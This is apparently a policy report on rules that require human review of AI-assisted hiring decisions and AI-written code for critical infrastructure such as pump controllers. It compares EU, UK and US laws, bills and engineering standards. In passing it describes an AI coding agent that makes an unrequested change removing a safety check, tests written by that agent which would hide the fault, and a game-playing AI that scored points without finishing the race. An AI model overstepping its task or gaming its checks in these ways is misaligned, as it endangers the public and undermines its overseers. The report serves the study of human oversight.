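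### Review after a rejection

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. The new law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's law covers tools whose output an employer uses to "make, guide, or assist a decision", as quoted in Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The tool must also materially influence a consequential decision, such as whether to hire someone. According to Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework*, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. California's rules on automated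 decisions depend instead on whether a person took part, so an employer whose recruiter carefully studies every CV alongside its score is outside those rules but probably still covered by Colorado's. Colorado exempts some tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review. A program that puts every CV into the same format might qualify, but it would be hard to claim the exemption for one that also scores each CV.

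When such a decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language, according to LegiList's summary of the law, *SB 189*. The applicant can ask to see the personal data that the tool used, correct factual errors, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the employer must explain these rights in the notice. The attorney general enforces the law and has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying what employers must disclose after an adverse outcome. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that applicants can't opt out of the tool beforehand.

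A Colorado employer would have to send explanations to all 900 rejected applicants but, like the British employer, would reconsider only those who asked. If 45 asked, and the tool had wrongly rejected 90 people who were no more likely to ask than anyone else, the employer would reconsider only four or five of those 90. People with a strong case may be more likely to ask, but someone the tool rejected because it misread their CV may assume that other applicants were better.

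Review on request has an advantage over an ordinary check before the decision, because the applicant can tell the reviewer something new. A recruiter comparing a score with a CV may not realise that the tool has attributed a ten-year job to the wrong person, but the applicant would notice this immediately on seeing the data. The main weakness is timing. If the applicant receives the explanation after 30 days, someone else may have already started the job, and it is unclear what reconsideration could then achieve.

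### Audits, notices and liability

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a form of system review. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before use, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days in advance. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 60 of 400 men and 30 of 300 women, the selection rates are 15% and 10%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 10 divided by 15, or 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to review individual rejections.

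The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's definition, as SHRM summarises it, an employer is covered only if it relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer that gives a test score 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each is therefore covered. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it is no longer covered, although the score may still decide between otherwise close candidates.

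Most recruiters form an impression from a score and a CV without assigning percentages to them, so an employer can easily argue that the score was never the most important factor. This argument would not work for the 900 rejected applicants, because the city's law covers screening as well as the final choice, and the score was the only factor in screening. It would work better for an employer whose recruiter opened all 1,000 applications, however briefly. Outsiders can't easily tell how often employers make such arguments, because a company that has published no audit may be breaking the law, may have concluded that its tool is not covered, or may not use a tool at all. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in 2025 and judged it ineffective.

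Under Illinois's HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act, an employer violates civil rights law if it uses AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and they must give notice that they use AI for these purposes. A recruiter's approval of each decision is not in itself a defence. If the tool disadvantages older applicants and the recruiter follows its recommendations, the employer is still responsible for the disparity.

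California's civil rights rules, which are separate from its privacy rules, work similarly. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing*, employers must test for bias or take other measures against discriminatory decisions, and must keep records for four years. Applicants have no right to opt out or appeal, but they can sue for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are trying to hold a software supplier liable as well as the employers that use its tools.

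### Cost, delay and the unions' case

Employers object most strongly to reviewing large numbers of applications. Argento and colleagues say the human involvement California describes may be impractical when a tool ranks thousands of online applicants for a few jobs. They advise employers to weigh the burden of review against the cost of complying with the rules.

The privacy agency estimates that the rules on automated decisions will cost about $448 million over ten years. Spread evenly over 5,233 firms, that is roughly $8,600 a year each. If a recruiter's time costs $50 an hour, reading the bottom 900 applications at three minutes each costs $2,250 per vacancy. A firm that fills four such vacancies a year would spend more on reading applications than on complying with the rules. The comparison is rough, because these are averages and some firms will use automated decisions for purposes other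 than hiring. Still, California's exemption will probably encourage human review mainly at firms that hire few people, and firms that hire many will often find it cheaper to accept the rules and leave rejections to the software.

Business groups have had some success in reducing these costs. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), complained that the first draft of the privacy rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The agency later cut its ten-year cost estimate for the whole package, which also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2025 predecessor of SB 947. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026) reports that he considered its advance-notice requirement for workers overly burdensome, and the 2026 bill required notice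 only afterwards. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) shows that hospitals still opposed the new bill as part of a coalition.

The enacted text of SB 947 lists evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews only as examples of what to review. An employer could comply with much less work by having someone check the system's own data. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) tells employers that a manager "will need to review" all the listed items, which may lead some to overestimate what the law requires.

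The unions base their case on the harm of losing a job. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argued for human oversight of decisions that affect "a worker's paycheck or livelihood". *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says that employers can choose from more than 550 products for monitoring and managing workers, and that such systems have mistakenly fired people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) accepts that automated systems can work at a speed and scale far beyond human ability, but warns that relying on them for life-changing decisions without proper oversight can be dangerous.

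Much of this reasoning would apply to applicants too, since a wrongful rejection can also deprive someone of a livelihood. But delay is a more serious objection in hiring than in dismissals. An employer can usually postpone a dismissal for a day while someone speaks to the manager, and it can consult colleagues and a personnel file. For most of the 900 applicants, it has only a CV and a score, and reading every CV would take a full-time recruiter more than a week. Applicants are also harder to organise than employees. The unions that sponsored SB 947 represent 2.3 million members, while people applying for the same job compete with one another and seldom know who the others are.

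## What review must AI-written code pass before it runs critical infrastructure?

The AI coding agent in the pump example has finished its work by the time the water utility installs the new program. The controller then runs ordinary code, which will stop the pump at the same water level every time. A different utility might connect an AI model to the pump and let the model decide from minute to minute when the pump runs. Most laws and bills on AI in critical infrastructure are about AI that operates equipment and have little to do with conventional software that AI has written, although summaries often confuse the two. AI-written code still has to pass review, but mostly under engineering standards, cybersecurity rules and organisations' own policies, many of which apply whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

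### Does the EU's AI Act cover the pump program?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The pump program probably does not fall under this entry, because it is not an AI system.

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat this ability as indispensable and, following the Act's preamble, exclude software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A lawyer could argue that the word "solely" keeps the pump program out of this exclusion, since a language model drafted its rules. The Commission also applies the definition to the phase in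 which developers build a system, and developers built the pump program with AI.

This argument is probably wrong. The coding agent made the inferences, and the program it wrote only compares a water level with a number. If an engineer had written the same forty lines, nobody would call them an AI system, and it would be odd for the law to treat identical programs differently. The preamble also gives only one example of what is not an AI system, so software that doesn't match it must still meet the definition to count as one. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

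Even an AI system falls under the infrastructure entry only if it is a safety component. Legislators narrowed this term in July 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, a component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation. Many pump programs are meant both to keep a tank full, which is automation, and to stop it from flooding the street, which is a safety function.

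The rest of the definition is harder to apply. It includes components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose, and a faulty pump program might do that. But the Act's preamble, quoted in the Austrian regulator RTR's *Risk levels of AI systems*, describes safety components of infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function". An extra alarm fits that description, but a control program doesn't, because an automatic pump can't run without it.

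For the entry to apply, an EU member state must also have designated the operator using the system as a "critical entity", according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same AI system could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but fall outside the entry at a small one.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for each sector, all of which involve AI operating within the infrastructure rather than code that AI wrote beforehand. The high-risk examples include AI that adjusts traffic lights, measures water pressure or predicts sewage overflows that would affect drinking water. AI that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, and neither is AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, if separate safety systems keep working.

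The draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutting down part of the grid, but not when a human operator checks the anomalies and the AI only enriches the operator's decisions. Most control rooms could plausibly fit either description. The draft also gives grid companies a reason to present their operators as reviewers, much as California's privacy rules give employers a reason to have recruiters review scores. But an operator who checks the AI's alerts can dismiss a false alarm but has no way to notice an anomaly the AI failed to flag.

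The coding agent, unlike the program it writes, is clearly an AI system. Providers don't regard such tools as high-risk, and Mistral AI's *Vibe Code* states this about the company's coding tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a disclaimer doesn't always keep a tool out of the high-risk category. If a provider presents a general-purpose tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the tool may count as intended for those uses.

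Still, an agent that drafts code for a pumping station on an engineer's laptop is not one of the station's safety components. That would change if the utility gave the agent live access to the controller and let it rewrite the safety settings during a storm. McCann FitzGerald lists six kinds of function that would bring an AI system within the entry, including controlling or supervising another system's safety function. The utility might also take on the legal duties of a provider by using a general-purpose tool this way.

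| What the AI does for the water utility | Likely position under the infrastructure entry in Annex III |
|---|---|
| Drafts a fixed pump program, which engineers install | Outside, because the program does not infer and the agent is not part of the station |
| Forecasts demand so that the pumps run when power is cheap | Outside, because this is optimisation |
| Predicts sewage overflows that would affect drinking water | High-risk if the utility is a designated critical entity |
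| Rewrites safety settings by itself while the station is running | Probably high-risk, on the same condition |

The high-risk duties start in December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but one used by a public authority must comply by August 2030. Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 would not require the utility to have a person approve each of the AI's actions.

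### Standards that apply whoever wrote the code

Engineering standards for control software predate AI-written code, and they require more checking where a failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, grades each function on four "safety integrity levels" and recommends stricter design and testing methods at higher levels. The pump's everyday program might fall outside the standard if a separate device cuts the power before the tank can overflow. That device would then perform the safety function, and changes to its software would have to meet much stricter requirements.

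Aviation has an especially clear scale. DO-178C, the guidance that aviation regulators accept for software on aircraft, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. The tests also become more searching. The guidance doesn't apply to pumps, but a line of pump code can show the difference. Suppose the line stops the pump if the water is too high or the sensor's signal is lost:

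- At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. One test with high water would be enough for this line.
- At level B, the developers also need a test in which neither condition holds and the pump keeps running.
- At level A, they must show that each condition can stop the pump by itself, so they have to test a lost signal separately.

These measures apply only to code that exists. If an AI agent left out the check for a lost signal, the tests could run every line and still miss the fault. DO-178C therefore requires developers to base their tests on the written requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise.

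It also covers code-generating tools, which engineers used long before language models. Developers who want to skip or reduce a check because they trust a tool's output must first "qualify" the tool by producing evidence that it reliably does what its specification requires. Otherwise, they must verify the output as they would hand-written code. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach and sets its strictest requirements for tools whose output can end up in the running program, such as compilers.

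A general-purpose language model would be very hard to qualify because it may write different code each time it gets the same request, and nobody has a complete specification of what it should write. An engineer can still use one to draft safety software, but the team has to verify the draft as if a colleague had written it. AI can save a lot of time writing code but much less checking it, which often costs more in this kind of work.

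Electricity companies in North America must also follow CIP-010, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that covers changes to the computers controlling the high-voltage grid. Under the fourth version, which took effect in 2022, companies must record what software their more important systems run, including custom programs, and must authorise and document changes. Before a change, they must identify which security controls the change could affect, and afterwards they must verify that those controls still work. For the systems with the highest impact, mainly at large control centres, they must also test the change beforehand where this is technically feasible.

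A substation falls into a lower category, so CIP-010 might require someone to authorise an AI-written change there without requiring a test first. Because the standard concerns cybersecurity, a company could also follow it exactly and still install a program that opens the wrong circuit breaker, if the program didn't affect passwords, network ports or other security controls.

### Selling AI-written code in Europe

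The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum security standards for software offered in the EU, whether a person or an AI wrote it. From December 2027, vendors must design their products for an appropriate level of security and sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also assess the risks, document the product and carry out due diligence on third-party components.

The Act does not explicitly require a person to read the code. But the law firm Bristows, in *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?*, doubts that a vendor could comply if much of its software came from "vibe-coding", in which people accept AI-written code without necessarily reading or understanding it. For example, an agent may add a library that nobody asked for. If nobody at the company notices, nobody will check it for vulnerabilities or list it in the documents the Act requires. Bristows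 sees no such conflict if developers use the same tools under close supervision, and thinks having both a person and a machine look at the code may well improve it.

The firm also responds to the objection that vibe-coding is only for prototypes. It says prototypes often end up in production and stay there, because a business can rarely justify paying to rewrite something that appears to work. This seems at least as likely at a utility, where a controller may run for decades and an engineer's quick fix can still be in use after the engineer has left.

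The Act covers software that vendors offer on the market, so it would seem to apply to a company that sells a utility its pump controller but not to a utility that writes a pump program for its own use. Because the Act focuses on security, it also leaves out many of the faults that matter most in a pumping station. For example, a program that stops the pump at the wrong level can flood a street even if it has no security flaw.

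### A rule that a person must approve the code

The UK Home Office, which is responsible for borders and policing, requires "suitably qualified and experienced people" to review and approve AI-assisted code before it reaches production, usually through code review and testing. The rule is in *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* (2026), a standard for the department's own engineers last updated in March. The team remains fully accountable for the code, and only people count as members of the team because the standard treats AI systems as tools.

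Engineers must also mark AI-assisted changes so that others can trace them. In the standard's example, someone adding a check on email addresses writes "[AI-assisted]" in the change description. After a failure, these labels would help investigators find every change an AI tool had made, though they can't show that anyone read the code carefully. Teams should also be able to show how they reviewed and approved the AI's output. Uber lacked this kind of evidence when it had to show Dutch judges what its risk team had done.

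The standard also requires engineers to test AI-assisted changes, hold them to the same security expectations as other code, and manage the risks of any libraries the AI suggests. They must assume the output may be wrong in ways that are not obvious at first, and plan how to detect and recover from failures.

The standard is less clear about whether a second person has to look at the code. Another of its examples describes AI-generated parts of a change that "have been reviewed and amended by the author". An engineer who asked for the code and then read it might satisfy the wording on approval, although a normal code review would involve a colleague. Unlike IEC 61508 and DO-178C, the standard also doesn't require stricter review where a fault could cause more harm. As written, it requires the same kind of approval for a spelling correction on a web page as for a change to a border-control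 database, so the team has to judge how closely to review each change.

### One change to a pump controller

Suppose the utility's tank is 5 metres deep. The old program starts the pump when the water falls to 3 metres and stops it at 4.5 metres, and the utility now wants it to stop at 4.2. The AI agent makes this change, but it also tidies up the code that reads the level sensor. The old program stopped the pump if it lost the sensor's signal, but the new one keeps using the last reading. If the signal fails at 3.9 metres while the tank is filling, the pump will keep running because the reading never reaches 4.2. With the water rising by 0.6 metres an hour, the tank will overflow an hour and 50 minutes later.

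No single rule described here prescribes every step that follows, but a careful utility might handle the change like this:

1. **Requirements check.** Before asking for any code, an engineer writes down what the program must do, including stopping the pump if the signal is lost, and notes that nothing else should change. AI can help to draft the list, but someone who knows the station has to decide what is safe there.
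2. **Code review.** A second engineer compares the old program with the new one. Replacing 4.5 with 4.2 should take one line, so a change of forty lines is a reason to ask what else the agent has done.
3. **Automated tests.** Software feeds the program different readings and checks its response. It can do this thousands of times overnight. But if the agent wrote the tests from its own code, they may treat carrying on with the last reading as correct, so a person has to compare the expected results with the requirements.
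4. **Simulation.** The utility connects the controller to a simulated tank and cuts the sensor's signal, and the simulated tank overflows. This step may also reveal a drawback of the change that the utility actually wanted. The pump now raises the water by 1.2 metres each time instead of 1.5, so at the same rates of filling and use it will start 25% more often. An engineer has to judge whether the motor can take it.
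5. **Authorisation.** Someone responsible for the station looks at the results and decides whether to install the program, and when. A dry Tuesday morning would be better than the night before a storm.
6. **Staged rollout.** The utility installs the program at one station, where an operator can run the pump by hand, and leaves the others as they are until it has seen the program cope with both quiet and busy days.
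7. **Rollback plan.** The utility keeps the old program ready and practises restoring it. It also decides in advance what would trigger a return to it, such as a water level above 4.3 metres.

The rollback plan is flawed because its trigger relies on the same sensor as the program. If the sensor is stuck at 3.9 metres, its reading will never pass 4.3, and the old program won't take over when the tank overflows. A second sensor would solve this, but only if someone thought about how the first might fail. The program might have passed every test in the utility's plan without revealing the problem.

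Software can do most of the testing, simulation, installation and rollback. People must decide what the program should do and what results to expect, and take responsibility for installing it. The need for a person is most disputable in code review, since another AI system could also compare the two programs. The Home Office would still require a person to approve the change. Under DO-178C, a developer that used an AI reviewer in place of a required check would have to qualify that AI as a tool.

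### California's SB 833

California's legislature tried to require human approval through SB 833, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote SB 947. It began as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. Later drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), replaced the proposed ban with human oversight. A person would have to monitor the AI system in real time, and review and approve "any plan or action" the system proposed before it was carried out.

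The bill covered only AI that state agencies used to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. *SB 833* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes McNerney's complaint that California had no standard approach to human oversight in these sectors. The committee worried that AI might pursue a goal in ways its users had not intended, and gave the example of a system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race.

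Approving every action would be difficult. An AI that adjusts a valve every ten seconds would take 8,640 actions a day, and reviewing them at a minute each would take 144 hours. Even if only one person had to watch the system at a time, a utility would need more than four full-time employees to cover each system around the clock. Legislators therefore added an exception. If an agency's oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system, the agency would instead review the system's actions periodically.

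An earlier draft had a much narrower exception, which applied only to existing systems critical to state infrastructure, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. The later wording would have let the agency's staff decide whether approval was too disruptive, and almost any system that acts quickly could have qualified. People would have reviewed such a system's actions only after they took effect.

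Prior approval is much more practical for code. A utility may change a pump program a few times a year, and it can usually wait a day for someone to read the new version. But SB 833 would not clearly have covered AI-written code. A state agency that used a coding agent only to draft a program could argue that it was not using the agent to operate or manage the infrastructure. Once installed, the program would run without producing plans for anyone to approve.

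The bill also required annual training for oversight staff and an annual assessment of each system. Drafts before the July 2025 amendments would have required reports of serious AI failures, within four hours in the most urgent cases. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting requirement because of concerns that included conflicts with other bills. The committee thought this dealt with the main objection from industry opponents, led by the trade group TechNet.

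The Senate had passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 before those changes. The bill then stalled in the Assembly, where a committee held it on 13 August 2026, after the 1 July deadline for agencies to have their oversight in place.

### SB 1011 and the power grid

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, a bill on electricity and gas. According to *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), the earlier bill had failed to get through the Assembly. SB 1011 covered utilities, including privately owned ones, but not water.

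The first version of SB 1011 came closer than SB 833 to covering AI-written code. CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026) says the bill applied to automated decision systems that utilities used to design, configure or operate infrastructure. That could have included an AI tool that configured a substation's controller, though an ordinary coding assistant might not count as a "decision system". The bill would have required that qualified staff be able to modify or override the output. High-risk systems would also have needed a safety plan and a period in "staging mode" before full use. If such a system contributed to an outage affecting more than 500 customers, the utility would have had 24 hours to report it and 30 days to submit an analysis of the cause.

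Legislators later replaced most of this detail with instructions to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities. The text as amended on 18 May, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), would have given the regulator until 1 January 2028 to set standards, including ones requiring human review and approval of any use of AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a "material operational impact". Using a language model to write a substation's program could well have qualified. The regulator could also have banned an AI model that it found would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. Publicly owned electric utilities would have had to adopt policies consistent with the standards.

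The May amendments also removed the requirements that would have made it harder for review to become a formality. The previous version required reviewers to have relevant expertise and enough time and information to evaluate the output. It also gave them the override authority and protection from pressure that Khan describes. The last version required only enough staff to support "meaningful human review" and let the regulator decide how many.

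Several of the unions that sponsored the bill represent utility workers, and protecting jobs was one of its stated aims. McNerney argued that unchecked AI could cause equipment failures, outages or life-threatening hazards. Opponents included San Diego Gas and Electric, Southern California Gas and the state's board for professional engineers. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), they argued that the regulator was not equipped to oversee AI models and might get in the way of useful ones. Utilities were already using AI to spot wildfires early, for instance, and the first results were good.

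CalChamber, the business group that had also objected to California's privacy rules, thought SB 1011's definition of AI was so broad that it would cover power plant controls and other systems that utilities had used for decades. The definition is close to the EU's, and both depend on whether a system can "infer" how to generate outputs. But the preamble to the EU's law excludes software that follows rules written only by people, and SB 1011 had no such exclusion. Utilities might therefore have had to argue over whether a controller infers anything, both for thirty-year-old controllers and for newer ones running AI-written code.

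The Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents publicly owned utilities, complained that its members would have had to adopt an AI policy even if they used no AI. The regulator's own costs, which customers would have paid through their bills, would probably have been several hundred thousand dollars a year or more, a modest amount compared with the cost of an outage.

SB 1011 passed three Senate committees, but McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May, before the full Senate voted. The two-year legislative session ended in November, so legislators would have to introduce either bill again. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted in its May analysis that the regulator had no specific safety requirements for AI that operates electricity and gas infrastructure, and that it might not know which AI models all the utilities were using.

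## Who qualifies as a reviewer?

Most rules on human review call for someone "competent" or "qualified" and let the organisation pick the person. To check an AI-written pump program, for example, a water utility could choose the engineer who maintains the pumps or a software developer who has never seen a pumping station. The engineer might miss a coding mistake, and the developer might not know that a valve at one station sticks in cold weather.

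Five things affect how useful a reviewer is:

- knowledge of the job or plant
- understanding of the AI tool, including the mistakes it tends to make
- authority to change the result
- access to other evidence, such as the CV behind a score or the previous version of a program
- independence from whoever benefits from approval, such as a project manager with a deadline

Knowledge and evidence help a reviewer notice a fault, while authority and independence make it easier to act on one.

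In California and the UK, a decision with a reviewer who qualifies falls outside the rules on automated decisions. But under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk tool stays high-risk no matter how closely people supervise it, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains. An employer with excellent recruiters still has to meet all the Act's duties for its hiring tool.

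### How the rules describe a reviewer

Under the AI Act, employers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The next paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves employers free to organise their own resources, so each employer decides what competence is necessary. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has the rank to overrule a score, but not whether they understand the score.

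Guidance on the GDPR is similarly brief. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the European test that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), the British regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making, says reviewers should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They should meet this and the other criteria for every decision they make about someone, so spot checks are not enough. The guidance is less demanding about evidence. It tells reviewers to take into account the data and factors "on which the decision was based", which could mean only what the software used. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee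 as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the example doesn't mention the manager asking the employee for an explanation or checking that the clock was right.

California's privacy rules are stricter about evidence because they also require the reviewer to look at other relevant information. The reviewer must also "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025). Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* says employers may need to train reviewers and write procedures for them. The three conditions don't include knowing the job, so someone who understood the scores but had never been inside a warehouse could review applications for warehouse work.

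None of these hiring rules requires a licence or an exam. Even the British draft, which uses the word "qualified", doesn't name a qualification. This is probably sensible, since many managers hire only once or twice a year and few would sit an exam to do it. But it also lets an employer call almost anyone competent until a regulator or court asks for proof.

| Rule | Job or plant | AI tool | Authority | Other evidence | Independence |
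|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Competence", not defined | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not for hiring |
| GDPR guidance | "Competence", not defined | Not spelled out | Yes | All relevant data | No |
| UK draft guidance | Not mentioned | Yes, in detail | Yes | Possibly only what the tool used | No |
| California's privacy rules | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 1011, April 2026 version (not enacted) | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | No, but protection from pressure |
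| California SB 833, July 2025 version (not enacted) | Not mentioned | Yearly AI safety training for the overseer | Yes, with an exception | Not mentioned | No |

### A recruiter, a manager and a vendor's employee

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applications wants someone to review the 900 with low scores. A junior recruiter could qualify under any of the hiring rules after some training, as long as they can advance a low-scoring applicant without asking permission. California's rules require the reviewer to have authority but don't mention rank. A commentary in National Law Review predicts that this requirement will push the work towards relatively "high-up" staff, but an employer could give its newest recruiter written authority to reverse any rejection. Making sure the recruiter feels able to use that authority is harder, especially if the hiring manager complains about every extra candidate.

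The hiring manager knows the job best and usually has the authority, but may not know what a score of 58 means. Training would fix that, though it wouldn't necessarily make the manager read the applications, as the ICO's case study of red, amber and green candidates showed. Managers also want to fill their vacancies quickly, which gives them a reason to simply accept the shortlist.

An employee of the company that sells the tool would understand the scores better than either of the other two. The wording of the hiring rules doesn't require the reviewer to work for the employer. If the employer handed over the CVs and the authority to decide, the vendor's employee could arguably satisfy California's three conditions. But this person might know very little about the job, and their company wants customers to believe the tool works. The vendor's employee is the weakest choice of the three, and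 only an independence requirement would clearly exclude them.

### Another person, department or organisation

Engineering standards do require independence, and they require more of it where a failure would do more harm. Under IEC 61508, someone must carry out a functional safety assessment, which is a judgement on whether the system will actually provide the safety it is supposed to. For the design and construction of the system and its software, the assessor's minimum independence depends on the safety integrity level:

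- At level 1, the assessor can be another person who had no direct responsibility for the work.
- At level 2, another person may be enough, but the assessor should come from another department if the design is unusually complex or new to the people building it.
- At level 3, the assessor must come from another department, or from another organisation if the design is complex or new.
- At level 4, the assessor must come from another organisation with separate management and resources.

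For some other stages, such as hazard analysis, who can do the assessment under the standard depends on the worst possible consequence of a failure. Another person is enough if a failure could cause only minor injuries, but another organisation must do the assessment if a failure could kill very many people.

A reviewer from a separate department is more independent because they report to a different manager. An engineer at a water utility will find it awkward to reject a new pump program that their own manager has promised by Friday. But outsiders know less about the plant, and the one person who remembers that a valve sticks may work on the team that wrote the program. A utility may need both kinds of reviewer. The expense is reasonable for a device that prevents a flood but hard to justify for a program that saves some electricity.

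In aviation, DO-178C generally requires only that the reviewer be someone other than the developer, and it requires this for more objectives as the danger from a software failure rises. The rule applies to 2 of the 26 objectives at level D, 5 of 62 at level C, 18 of 69 at level B and 30 of 71 at level A. At levels A and B, for instance, someone other than the developer must check that the code meets the detailed requirements, while at level C the developer can do this check alone.

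Ordinary code review falls somewhere in between. Software teams usually require a second person to approve a change, but this can be any colleague with permission to approve changes, including one who joined last week or who wants the author to approve a change of their own. Some teams require named people to approve changes to sensitive files. These reviewers know the code, but they may well share the author's deadline.

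### The engineer who prompted the AI

If an engineer asks an AI agent for a program and then reads what it wrote, the utility might claim that it already has an author, the agent, and a reviewer, the engineer. The engineer did not write the code and can read it with fairly fresh eyes. If the engineer asked the agent to change one water level and it also rewrote the code that reads the sensor, the engineer has a good chance of noticing.

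The safest rule is to treat whoever prompted the AI as the code's author, because that person can miss mistakes in their own request. An engineer who forgot to tell the agent that a pump must stop if its sensor's signal is lost probably won't think of it when reading the program either, but a colleague who starts from the pumping station's requirements might. The engineer's reading is still useful, but it isn't an independent review.

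Treating the person who uses AI to write code as its author fits the existing rules reasonably well. The UK Home Office calls the person who submits AI-generated code its author. Under DO-178C, the engineer would still be the developer, and someone else would have to satisfy any objective that requires independence. When GitHub, the largest site for sharing and reviewing code, released an AI coding agent in May 2025, it barred the developer who had requested a change from approving it.

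Where independence applies, DO-178C also calls for someone other than the code's developer to create its tests. A team that has the same agent write both the code and the tests from the same prompt loses much of the benefit of that rule, even if two engineers type the requests.

It is sometimes unclear who counts as the author and who counts as the reviewer. An agent that monitors the pumps might propose a new program overnight without being asked. The first engineer to read it in the morning would be more of a reviewer than an author, but nobody would understand the program as an author should. Or a second engineer might review an AI-written change, dislike ten lines and ask the agent to redo them. That engineer has helped to write those ten lines, so someone else should read them.

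### The overseers in California's infrastructure bills

California's SB 833 would have required each state agency that used AI to run critical infrastructure to designate at least one employee as its "oversight personnel", but it did not require that employee to have any knowledge of dams, roads or power lines. According to the bill analysis listed under CalMatters, the employee would have taken a yearly course in AI safety and risk management designed by the state's Department of Technology.

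It also didn't require the trained employee to review anything before it took effect. The employee had to set up a system in which "a human" approved the AI's plans, but that human could have been someone who had never taken the course. Each year the same employee would have assessed whether the agency was complying with the law and whether the oversight they had set up needed changing. They would have sent a summary to the Department of Technology, but the public would have had no right to see it.

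The first version of SB 1011, the bill on electricity and gas, had the only licensing requirement in these laws and bills. It required a licensed engineer to approve any output of a high-risk system that amounted to an "engineering decision". According to the Senate energy committee's analysis (listed under GovBuddy), this included configuration changes at substations, but only where a licensed engineer already had to do or review the work. California doesn't require a license for much of the engineering that utilities' own employees do, so the clause might have covered less than it seemed to.

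By April, legislators had replaced the licence with requirements on expertise, time, authority and pressure, which they later dropped. According to GovBuddy, reviewers needed expertise in the part of the utility's operations that the AI affected. Someone who had run substations for twenty years but knew nothing about language models could have qualified. California's privacy rules, by contrast, would allow a reviewer who can interpret the tool's output but doesn't know the work. A utility would do better with someone who has both kinds of knowledge, or with two people who each have one kind and consult each other.

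The April version also required utilities to show that they had enough of these reviewers, so that understaffing would not turn review into a formality.

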